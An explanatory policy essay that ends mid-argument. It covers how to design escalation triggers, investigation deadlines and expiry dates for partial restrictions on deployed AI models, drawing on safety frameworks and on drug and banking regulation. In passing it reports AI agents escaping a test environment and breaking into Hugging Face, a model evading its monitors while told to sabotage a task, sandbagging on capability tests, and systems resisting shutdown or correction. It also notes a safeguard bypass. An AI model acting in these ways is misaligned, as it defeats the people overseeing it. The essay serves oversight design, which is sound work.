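# Escalation triggers and expiry dates for partial restrictions on AI models

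## What a partial restriction is and why it can outlast its purpose

A company that suspects a problem with one of its AI models can impose a partial restriction, which limits who may use the model, how much, for what or with which permissions, while the model keeps running. For example, the company can accept fewer requests, drop a group of customers, cut the model off from the internet or forbid a particular use. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do this because they mostly keep their strongest models on servers they control. Customers reach those models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. A full shutdown ends all use, inside and outside the company, until someone clears the model.

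Partial restrictions are most appealing when the evidence is incomplete. A test may suggest, but not prove, that a model can break into well-defended computer systems, or a few users may have found a way past its safeguards. Shutting the model down could needlessly cut off thousands of customers, but ignoring the evidence could be reckless. A restriction lowers the danger while people investigate. But most problems arise because the restriction doesn't ensure that anyone investigates or acts on the result.

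### The kinds of restriction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper that draws on cybersecurity incident response, lists ways a developer can restrict a model. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what it can do and what people may use it for, or shut it down entirely. A developer can also combine limits. For example, it might let only outside auditors fine-tune a model (give it extra training for a particular task), or restrict the model's freedom to act alone only in high-stakes settings.

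Three years later much of this is an ordinary commercial feature. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing a model in use against the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter look at Amazon. Fifteen had a working commercial basis, including all seven that intervene directly in what a model or its users can do. The two lists line up roughly like this:

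| Kind | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | What Ansari found on commercial platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block named users or groups; keep access only for an approved list | Access control by organization, project or key; limits by region |
| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications | Caps on requests and on the volume of text, set per customer |
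| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs; forbid fine-tuning; shorten the text a model can consider at once; reduce its autonomy | Output filters; rules on which actions an agent may take |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications; offer a narrower model; withdraw tools | Tool permissions; isolated environments for running tools; usage policies backed by suspension |
| Full shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Suspension of customers; retirement of model versions |

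Ansari rates a control "deployable" when a major provider has the technical basis for it in production. A control with that rating might still fail to satisfy a regulator or withstand a determined opponent. Someone who can retrain a model can often remove the refusals and filters built into it. Bans on particular uses look weakest. According to O'Brien and colleagues, such a ban requires the developer to know its customers and their business, but Ansari reports that the platforms offer authenticated accounts and traceable requests, which fall short of a full identity check. None of these controls help with a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download, so O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out.

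A restriction also has to rest on a distinction the platform can enforce. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access did not return until July 1, after the company had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that prompted the order.

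### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI gave a fuller example two months later, this time by restricting itself. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, its published policy for testing its most capable models and responding to severe risks. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI was already worried because in July some 700 of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

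OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a partial restriction on internal work with the model Astra. The company introduced stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection of the model's weights. It then paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Other work with Astra continued, with automated monitors watching the model's reasoning and interrupting high-risk actions. OpenAI announced no end date for the restriction and no stricter step to follow if the evidence got worse.

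The pause had a return condition, a repair required before normal work resumes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each paused piece of work stayed paused until staff brought it into line with the new safeguards. That is a sensible engineering rule, but it doesn't limit how long the pause may last or settle anything about the model as a whole.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the secure environment, with safety research given priority. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, was also on hold. It restarted on August 28. (The Astra limits were separate from a two-week training pause that OpenAI dates to the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.) On September 1, OpenAI's *Path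 to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model on September 3, 27 days after announcing the limits, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a stricter step than pausing only the work that fell short of new controls. It requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The partial pause was not clearly a breach, because on August 7 OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and it may have regarded the new controls as the standard the clause calls for. But its announcement that day did not mention the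 clause, and OpenAI, which stood to lose from a halt, was also the one deciding whether the condition applied.

### How a restriction goes wrong

A restriction can stay in place even though the model is safe, or even though the model ought to be shut down. It can also weaken as permissions are restored one by one, before anyone has established what was wrong. These failures need different remedies, partly because different people cause them.

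A restriction may stay in place even if the alarming result behind it came from a faulty test, because whoever lifts it takes responsibility for a judgment that may later prove wrong in public. Leaving it in place carries no such risk. The harm from waiting is real but hard to see, because it consists of work that never gets done. OpenAI expected Astra's launch safeguards to slow some legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems, and nobody records the vulnerabilities that a defender fails to find. This argument rests on incentives, and it should apply most to regulators and safety teams, who are blamed for an accident and gain little from the model's success.

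The harm from waiting is just as hard to see when the model is dangerous. Suppose a restricted model has a 1% chance each month of causing a severe incident. The chance of six quiet months in a row is then about 94%, so half a year of calm will feel reassuring but barely distinguishes this model from a harmless one. Meanwhile, more customers start using the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to deepen as more people adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses, and they expect customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to push harder against restrictions as a result. They contrast this with Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's withdrawal of its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. A partial restriction has the benefit of keeping the service running, but this also allows the losses from an eventual shutdown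 to grow. Competitive pressure adds to those losses.

People also usually don't intervene when AI systems do harm. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained for analysis, though a stop was not necessarily warranted each time. When nobody stopped a system that was causing informational, economic or social harm, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but lacked clear authority to do so.

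Fading is probably the hardest of the three to notice. A restriction fades as one customer after another gets an exemption for a good reason and the investigators move on to a newer model. No single decision ends the restriction, so no one has to say whether the suspicion was right. O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting the whole response under "a clear owner", perhaps a security operations center, the round-the-clock team that many companies already have for cyberattacks. They want an owner mainly for coordination and decisive action, but one is needed at least as much at the end of a case, when the urgency has gone. There is little outside pressure to close a case properly. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven, and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

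The rules for judging a restriction can also change while it is in force. OpenAI was rewriting its framework while the Astra limits were in place, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had decent reasons, since models had begun to reach thresholds it had first imagined years earlier. Still, if a developer imposes a restriction under one set of rules and decides whether to lift it under another, outsiders will struggle to check the decision.

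Astra's limits did lead to a published finding, and quickly. OpenAI's interest in launching a flagship model probably helped, because it gave the company a strong reason to avoid a long restriction. That interest gives much less protection against lifting a restriction too early. OpenAI reported at release that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instructed it to sabotage a task, and monitoring was one of the safeguards on which the release relied. The decision to release may well have been right, because the company treated alignment training as the main defense and monitoring as a further layer, but nothing it had announced on August 7 would have required a different decision.

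### Three remedies

Whoever imposes a restriction can include the remedies from the start. An escalation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that tightens the restriction, which guards against leaving a dangerous model under a light limit. A deadline for the investigation is paired with a default rule, which determines whether the restriction tightens, stays or ends if the deadline passes without a decision. An expiry date ends the restriction unless someone with authority renews it, so a limit on a safe model cannot continue through neglect.

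Each of these can do damage without the others. An expiry date alone, for instance, would turn an unfinished investigation into an automatic release.

### Time inconsistency

All three remedies are promises about a future date, and the person who makes them will see the situation differently when that date arrives. A promise that was worth making in advance may then be worth breaking, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

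Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer restricts a suspect model and promises the regulator a full shutdown if the investigation has no answer by day 30. In return, the regulator lets the model run in the meantime, which is worth $10 million to the developer. The developer estimates a one-in-five chance of missing the deadline. A shutdown would then cost it $30 million in business and save it $12 million in expected liability, a net loss of $18 million. A promise it intends to keep is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × 18 = $6.4 million, so the developer should make it. But if day 30 comes with no answer, the developer keeps the $10 million whether or not it shuts the model down. Since a shutdown would now only lose it $18 million, it will break the promise unless doing so costs more than that in fines, reputation or departing staff.

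Because the developer is free to change its mind, a regulator who can do the same arithmetic will not believe the promise on day one, and the developer never gets its $10 million. An if-then commitment, a promise to take a named safety measure if a named capability or event appears, has the same weakness.

A developer sometimes changes course because it has learned something new. If evidence arrives on day 20 that the original test was faulty, dropping the planned shutdown is reasonable. In the time-inconsistent case, the developer drops the shutdown even though nothing unexpected has happened, since it knew from the start that it might miss the deadline and that a shutdown would hurt. Outsiders may find the two cases hard to tell apart, because a developer that wants to escape its promise will look for new evidence to cite.

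Regulators can have a reason to keep a restriction after it has served its purpose. An agency might win a developer's cooperation by promising that a restriction will expire after 90 days unless the investigation turns up something new. By day 90 the agency already has that cooperation, and the official who lets the restriction lapse will be blamed if the model then does harm. Renewing it is safer for that official, even if the investigation found nothing new.

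## Choosing the evidence that tightens a restriction

An escalation trigger specifies, before anyone is under pressure, which evidence will tighten a restriction. Developers already make similar promises, called if-then commitments, but they designed those mostly for models they had not yet released. A restricted model that is already running can show other signs of danger, and someone has to decide how serious they are.

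### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In his formula, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to build them. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire, the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to give advice good enough that a malicious person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably block attempts to get that advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy nor keep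 the model.

The hard part is finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire. Ideally, testers would give talented novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat channel, to learn where novices most need help. Most often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably can't guide a weapons project, but passing them doesn't show that it can. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by requiring the protections once tests suggest the capability is near.

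Easy tests are useful for clearing a model but much less useful once it is under suspicion, because a good score on an easy test may be what raised the suspicion. A trigger for a suspect model should be based on a harder test or another kind of evidence.

If-then commitments appealed to people who expected dangerous AI capabilities soon, because they could expect protections soon too, and to skeptics, because they were agreeing to little more than some testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks along these lines by the time of Karnofsky's primer. Twelve companies had done so when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them.

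### What the current frameworks promise about halting

The three best-known frameworks all contain some promise to stop or wait. The entries below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from Perez's reading of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

| Developer | Condition | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
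| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and a clear lead over rivals | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Anthropic | All rivals with such models can show strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a Critical capability threshold | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
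| Google DeepMind | The risk left after safeguards is unacceptable | Withhold deployment |

Both of Anthropic's promises are competitor clauses, which make a safety commitment depend on what rival developers do. They replaced an unconditional commitment that the company dropped in February 2026. Neither promise applies if a rival has an equally capable model and poor safety measures. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the clauses don't cover.

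Perez concludes that none of the three frameworks covers a model that is already running. Stelling and colleagues also noted that OpenAI's promise to halt development does not cover withdrawing a model from use. Google DeepMind's promise, as Perez describes it, concerns a judgment made before release. This is narrower than the company's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes as promising to pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols, if a model reached the test thresholds before protections were ready.

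For Anthropic, Perez's finding is slightly too strong. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains its decisions about whether to continue deploying them. Its statement about pausing mentions deployment as well as development. The reports give Anthropic a regular occasion to withdraw a deployed model, but its policy lists no event that would require it to. The May 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues scored, mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but version 3.4 does not. None of the three policies contains a ready-made trigger for restricting a suspect model.

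Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if they determine that its systemic risks are unacceptable. Under a separate provision of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require those steps, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These provisions apply to models already in use, but a trigger also has to specify the evidence for judging a risk unacceptable.

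### Capability scores

A capability score can reveal danger before the model has hurt anyone, and a company can schedule the test for a particular day. But the score doesn't measure what a model tends to do, so a model with modest scores may deceive its operators and one with alarming scores may behave well. The score may also be too low, because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or because the model hid it, which researchers call sandbagging.

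A developer that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything, by testing with less effort than a real attacker would make. Developers can also under-test without bad intent. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in a log of policy changes that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

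A developer can also change the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds in July 2025, and that the final framework, released in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI may have had other reasons for removing them, but an outsider cannot tell.

Capability scores can also trigger a restriction too late. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that this is a basic problem for any plan to shut down an AI once its general capability becomes dangerous. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. By the time a system is capable enough to meet the trigger, it may already be able to prevent its own shutdown.

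Conitzer's paper starts from this premise and does not test it. The premise depends on the system pursuing goals fairly consistently, and on its capability rising far enough between tests to pass from harmless to uncontrollable. Real incidents provide little evidence about it. Perez found only two cases of resistance to interruption among 1,213 incidents: a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and a chatbot, Grok, that resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither closely resembles Conitzer's scenario. But only about a tenth of the incidents involved systems that could act with much independence, so the rarity of resistance proves little about more capable systems.

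A regulator would not need to accept the whole argument to act on it. The possibility of late detection is enough to justify an earlier trigger, which does little harm if it proves unnecessary.

The usual remedy is a buffer, but buffers are hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, but the company later acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.

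Conitzer proposes giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down, keeping it in a deliberately weak enclosure and placing its off switch just outside. Any worrying ability would let the system break out, reach the switch and turn itself off. Conitzer discusses many open problems with the plan, but one part is useful for ordinary triggers. The enclosure opens in response to specific early signs, such as solving puzzles about other people's beliefs, which should be easier than manipulating people. A company restricting a suspect model could likewise tie its trigger to a narrow skill that the feared capability requires, and test for that skill often.

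### Observed acts

Suppose a model's scores are unremarkable, but staff discover that it has been switching off the software that monitors it. A trigger based on observed acts would tighten the restriction at once, without debate about what the model could do in theory.

Two American states have already written a definition that could serve as a trigger for tightening a restriction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report certain critical safety incidents. One such incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. As Perez points out, neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model after such an incident, but a company or regulator could attach a consequence to the same definition.

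The definition excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. This is sensible for a reporting law, since developers would otherwise have a reason to stop looking for bad behavior. But it probably also excludes Astra's evasion of OpenAI's monitors, which occurred when testers told the model to sabotage a task. For a model already under suspicion, a better rule would count such results but have them trigger a milder step, such as closer monitoring.

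A trigger of this kind fires only if someone sees the act, so it misses a dangerous model that hasn't misbehaved yet or that misbehaves unobserved. Conitzer notes that monitoring is especially difficult if the AI tries to avoid detection, since people may not know what to look for. The developer can also make the trigger less likely to fire by keeping fewer records, or by deciding that an incident was a test, a software fault or too minor to matter. The restriction should therefore specify how much monitoring is required and treat a gap in the records as a reason to tighten.

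### Incidents outside the company

Outside incidents can expose dangers that the developer's tests and monitors missed, and the developer can't keep them hidden by choosing not to look. Regulators in other fields rely heavily on such incidents. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, similarly requires developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and allows the authorities to order a suspension.

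A trigger based on incidents acts only after somebody has suffered harm or come close to it. The victim also may not know which model was responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as Perez recounts, Hugging Face blocked the attack but could not tell who was behind it. Four days passed before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. A trigger worded "if the model causes a serious incident" would not have taken effect during those four days. The trigger could instead tighten the restriction temporarily whenever the developer learns of an attack that its model might have carried out and cannot rule the model out within, say, 24 hours.

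That would make the trigger easier for outsiders to abuse. A rival or a prankster could stage an incident or blame the model for an ordinary cyberattack. The developer can also dispute the cause for weeks or blame the user. A temporary step limits the damage from both, because it takes effect before the dispute is settled and does little lasting harm if the accusation is false.

### Lost safeguards

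Sometimes a model is known to be dangerous, but a safeguard makes it acceptable to run. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. When a bypass prompted a government order against both, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

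These are reasonable things to argue about, but a developer and a regulator could have settled most of them before release. They could have agreed how wide a bypass must be, whether rival models matter, and whether anyone must show harm. (Requiring harm would defeat much of the purpose, since the appeal of this trigger is that it can fire first.)

Safeguards are also easier to measure than most dangers. Testers can attempt a fixed number of forbidden requests and count how many succeed. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

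The count is unreliable if the developer hires weak testers or trains its filter on the requests they will use. A filter that has learned to block one demonstrated bypass will pass a retest with that bypass even if a variation would still get through, so each test needs new requests. The test also can't reveal dangers that the safeguard was never supposed to stop, such as a model that sabotages its own developer's research.

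### When the restricted party is the judge

Most triggers in the current frameworks are self-judging, meaning that the party under restriction decides whether the condition is met. Under Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it is. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about deployment. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes final decisions, although the board can reverse them. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed parts of that update but found that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

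There is a decent case for letting developers judge the evidence. They know their models best, hold the records, and can act within hours, while an outside body might need weeks just to get access. Anthropic has also added some checks. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, can request an outside review of a risk report, and at least 200 employees see each report without redactions. Even so, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, concludes that the company's new reports and safety roadmap still rely largely on self-reporting.

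The judge's interests matter most when the evidence is unclear. If a model has clearly helped someone build a weapon, almost any judge will reach the same conclusion. But companies use partial restrictions when the answer isn't clear, and a developer with a product to sell can then choose, in good faith, the interpretation that suits it.

The wording of a trigger determines what happens when tests are inconclusive. A trigger that fires "if tests show" a dangerous capability leaves the restriction unchanged, while one that fires "unless tests rule out" the capability tightens it, so the developer has to show that the capability is absent. OpenAI used the stricter standard for Astra in August, acting because it could not rule out Critical capability.

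The stricter wording also has a drawback, because it may become impossible to rule anything out as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic stopped relying on that judgment alone. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and that condition is much easier to check.

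### How firm the promises are

Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy to pause development if it can't achieve the safeguards it requires. A score of 50% means the framework addresses the criterion moderately well, but with important gaps.

| Score for putting development on hold | Companies |
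|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| 25% | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

Even the four leaders had large loopholes. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from a rival could release Meta from the promise. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This covers a running model but doesn't commit xAI to act, so its 50% score seems generous because the scorers say they mark down discretionary language.

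The scores measure published wording, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Anthropic's score is also for its 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. Still, outsiders must rely mostly on the wording to judge whether a company has kept a promise.

A few words can matter a lot in a threshold. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research referred to AI development "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which removed both the example figure and the comparison years.

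Suppose progress averaged 1 unit a year in 2020–2024, rose to 1.8 in 2025 and reached 2.2 in 2026. Under the older wording, a critic could say that 2.2 is more than double the baseline. Under the newer wording, the company could reply that 2025 also counts as history, and that progress is only 22% faster than it was then. Both sides would have a case, so the threshold would no longer settle the dispute.

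Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most need strict governance. It may also have decided that "2x" was the wrong number or that nobody could measure it. But Stelling and colleagues found the new definitions less precise in cybersecurity and biology as well as AI research.

Even a numerical threshold is usable only if everyone knows what it measures, what it is compared with and who will measure it. Anthropic's version of the same threshold also refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, and the company has had to clarify it twice this year. In April it explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

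### What a usable trigger contains

A usable trigger has a measurable condition, a named judge, a test date and a stated next level of restriction. Suppose a company suspects that a coding model's safeguards against hacking are weak, and has already cut off the model's internet access. It could commit to a test on March 14 in which testers spend 40 hours trying to get the model's help with 100 new hacking tasks. If they succeeded with more than two, or couldn't complete the test, the head of safeguards would close the model to everyone except vetted security firms within 24 hours. A promise to "consider further measures if significant weaknesses emerge" would lack all four elements.

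The limit of two is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check whether the model exceeded it. Fixing the hours prevents a low count that only reflects a lack of effort. The clause about an incomplete test prevents the company from benefiting from delay or confusion.

Naming a judge obliges one person to act and to answer for not acting. That person needs the authority to restrict the model without approval from whoever is responsible for its sales. But authority alone may not be enough. Perez found 972 incidents in which nobody stopped a harmful system, and in 340 of them a stop was available. So the trigger should state that the judge "will" tighten the restriction, not that the judge "may".

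Without a set date for the test, a company can avoid an unwelcome result by never running it. Dates sometimes slip for good reasons. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month interval ended, then extended the interval to six months so its teams would not have to rush. Six months may be fine for routine checks, but it is a long time to leave a suspect model in use. A company should also repeat the test whenever it gives the model new tools or more users.

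The company must be able to impose the next level of restriction quickly. Under Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, teams should record how long a rollback, or switching off a feature, takes to reach every place where the system runs. For an AI agent, the next level should also specify which passwords and permissions to revoke and what to do with unfinished tasks, because stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop the work. Perez explains that the program running an agent may continue with instructions the model has already issued, or switch to another tool if it loses access to one.

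A company can use several triggers at once, since a test score, an act by the model, an outside incident and a broken safeguard reveal different dangers. More triggers also mean more false alarms. Four independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, would produce at least one in about 19% of months. The response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. After one unexplained act, the company might cut off the model's internet access for a week, while a confirmed break-in could justify a full shutdown.

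## Setting a deadline for the investigation and a consequence for missing it

A trigger can only respond to evidence that somebody collects. If a company restricts a suspect model and then stops testing it, no result will exceed the trigger's limit, and the restriction will stay unchanged. A deadline requires the investigators to report by a set day, and a default rule specifies what happens if they don't.

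Whoever designs the restriction has to decide what starts the investigation period, what counts as a finished investigation, who may extend the deadline and which default rule applies if it is missed. The default rule probably matters most, because it affects whether the company wants the investigation to finish.

### What starts the clock

The investigation deadline is safest when counted from an event whose date is hard to change, such as the day the restriction takes effect. If it runs from the day the company "opens a formal case" or "confirms a problem", the company can postpone the deadline by delaying that step.

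The nearest AI rule has a similar weakness. Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, a national market surveillance authority (the body that checks products on sale) must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*). But Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation and doesn't require any restriction in the meantime, so an authority could study a system for a year without restricting it.

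Inaction favors the company before the finding, but the article is much firmer afterwards. If the company doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system on its national market. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, so inaction at this stage favors the restriction. The period is 30 days for practices that the Act bans outright.

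The 15-day limit also depends on a finding that the system breaks the Act, which differs from a finding that it is dangerous. The deadline for investigating a suspect model should be counted from when the suspicion arises. For example, the count could start when the restriction takes effect or 24 hours after an employee logs the result that prompted it, whichever is earlier. Managers would then gain no time by leaving the case unopened, although they could still discourage employees from logging such results.

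### What counts as a finished investigation

An investigation can end on time with a report that recommends more investigation. US drug regulation has a way to prevent this. FDA, the US drug regulator, defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one already under way. The hold can be complete or partial. According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a partial hold may let patients already in the trial keep receiving the drug while the company enrolls nobody new.

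FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days of imposing it. The company must then address every deficiency listed in that letter. Under FDA's published procedures, the agency has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it, but that period starts only when the company has submitted a complete response.

An AI restriction could begin with a list of questions. If a company suspects that a coding model has been hiding flaws in the software it writes, the investigators might have to establish how often this happened, whether they can reproduce it, whether it affects the version customers use, and whether a proposed repair works on new tasks. Their report should separate observations from inferences and state how confident they are in each competing explanation. Leaving any question unanswered should count as missing the deadline. This is harsh on investigators working hard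 on a difficult problem, but otherwise a company could delay indefinitely by submitting inconclusive reports.

Investigators can reach different answers for different uses. In early July 2014 the FDA put a trial of the drug TKM-Ebola on hold because healthy volunteers who took it had raised levels of cytokines, proteins involved in inflammation. In August it changed this to a partial hold, which made it possible to treat people infected with Ebola, according to *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*. A risk that is too high for a healthy volunteer may be worth taking for someone with a deadly disease. Investigators could likewise clear an AI model for drafting documents but not for running unattended on a company's servers.

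The deadline must also leave time for enough tests. Suppose that clearing the coding model requires 95% confidence that it plants flaws in fewer than 1% of tasks. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flaws in n independent tasks would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A team that can run and check 20 tasks a day therefore needs 15 days, even if every result is clean. With a 10-day deadline it would complete only 200 tasks, and a model that plants flaws in 1% of them would still have a 13% chance of passing. The team would have to either miss the deadline or clear the model on weaker evidence than it had promised. (The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell a test from real work. If it can, more tests of the same kind may not help.)

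### Who may extend the deadline, and how often

Investigations often run late for good reasons, so a rule that allows no extensions would be too rigid. But extensions can easily become routine. South Korea's drug regulator requires some companies to study a drug after approval, within four or six years. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 such studies and found that companies finished seven late, by an average of 2.3 years. The regulator extended the deadline every time, without penalty. The companies had struggled to enroll enough patients, which is a believable reason for delay, but the penalty-free extensions gave them little incentive to try harder.

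Pausing the clock is another way to extend a deadline. When the European Medicines Agency reviews a drug, it stops the clock while the company prepares answers to its questions. For advanced therapies, which use genes, cells or tissues, *Impact of regulatory measures on the approval timelines* found that the clock was stopped for a median of 164 days, and in one case for 1,351. Just over half of the products went through more than one round of stops. A drug company usually wants these pauses to be short because it can't sell the drug until the review ends. An AI company whose restricted model is still earning money might be happy with a long pause, so it should not be able to stop the clock by answering slowly.

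American banking law is much stricter. In 1991 Congress created a system called prompt corrective action, which forces regulators to act as a bank's capital (its cushion against losses) shrinks. The lowest category, "critically undercapitalized", covers banks whose tangible equity is 2% of their assets or less. The statute, reproduced on the US government's govinfo site, gives the regulator 90 days to put such a bank into receivership, which means handing it to an official who sells it or winds it up.

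The regulator can do something else instead if it documents why and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees in writing, but that decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell that low, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is if the bank meets several conditions, including positive net worth, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they don't expect it to fail.

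The regulators largely kept to this timetable. Between January 2006 and March 2010, they closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, according to the *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011) by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve.

The rule gives the FDIC a say over delay. The FDIC insures the deposits, so it pays if a bank's losses grow. No comparable body pays when an AI model causes harm. The closest substitute may be requiring two signatures for an extension, one from a regulator and one from a senior employee whose pay doesn't depend on the model's sales. A sensible rule for AI models might allow one extension, half as long as the original period, and require a published list of the unanswered questions. The restriction should also tighten by one level during the extension,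 so that asking for more time always has a drawback.

### Why a company may prefer not to finish

Suppose a partial restriction costs the company c a day in lost business, and a full shutdown costs a larger amount, C. If the company finishes its investigation, there is a probability q that it will have to shut the model down. Otherwise the restriction ends and the cost falls to zero. The company's expected loss after finishing the investigation is therefore qC a day, ignoring the cost of the investigation itself.

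If the restriction simply stays in place after a missed deadline, a company that never finishes loses c a day. It therefore gains by stalling whenever

c < qC.

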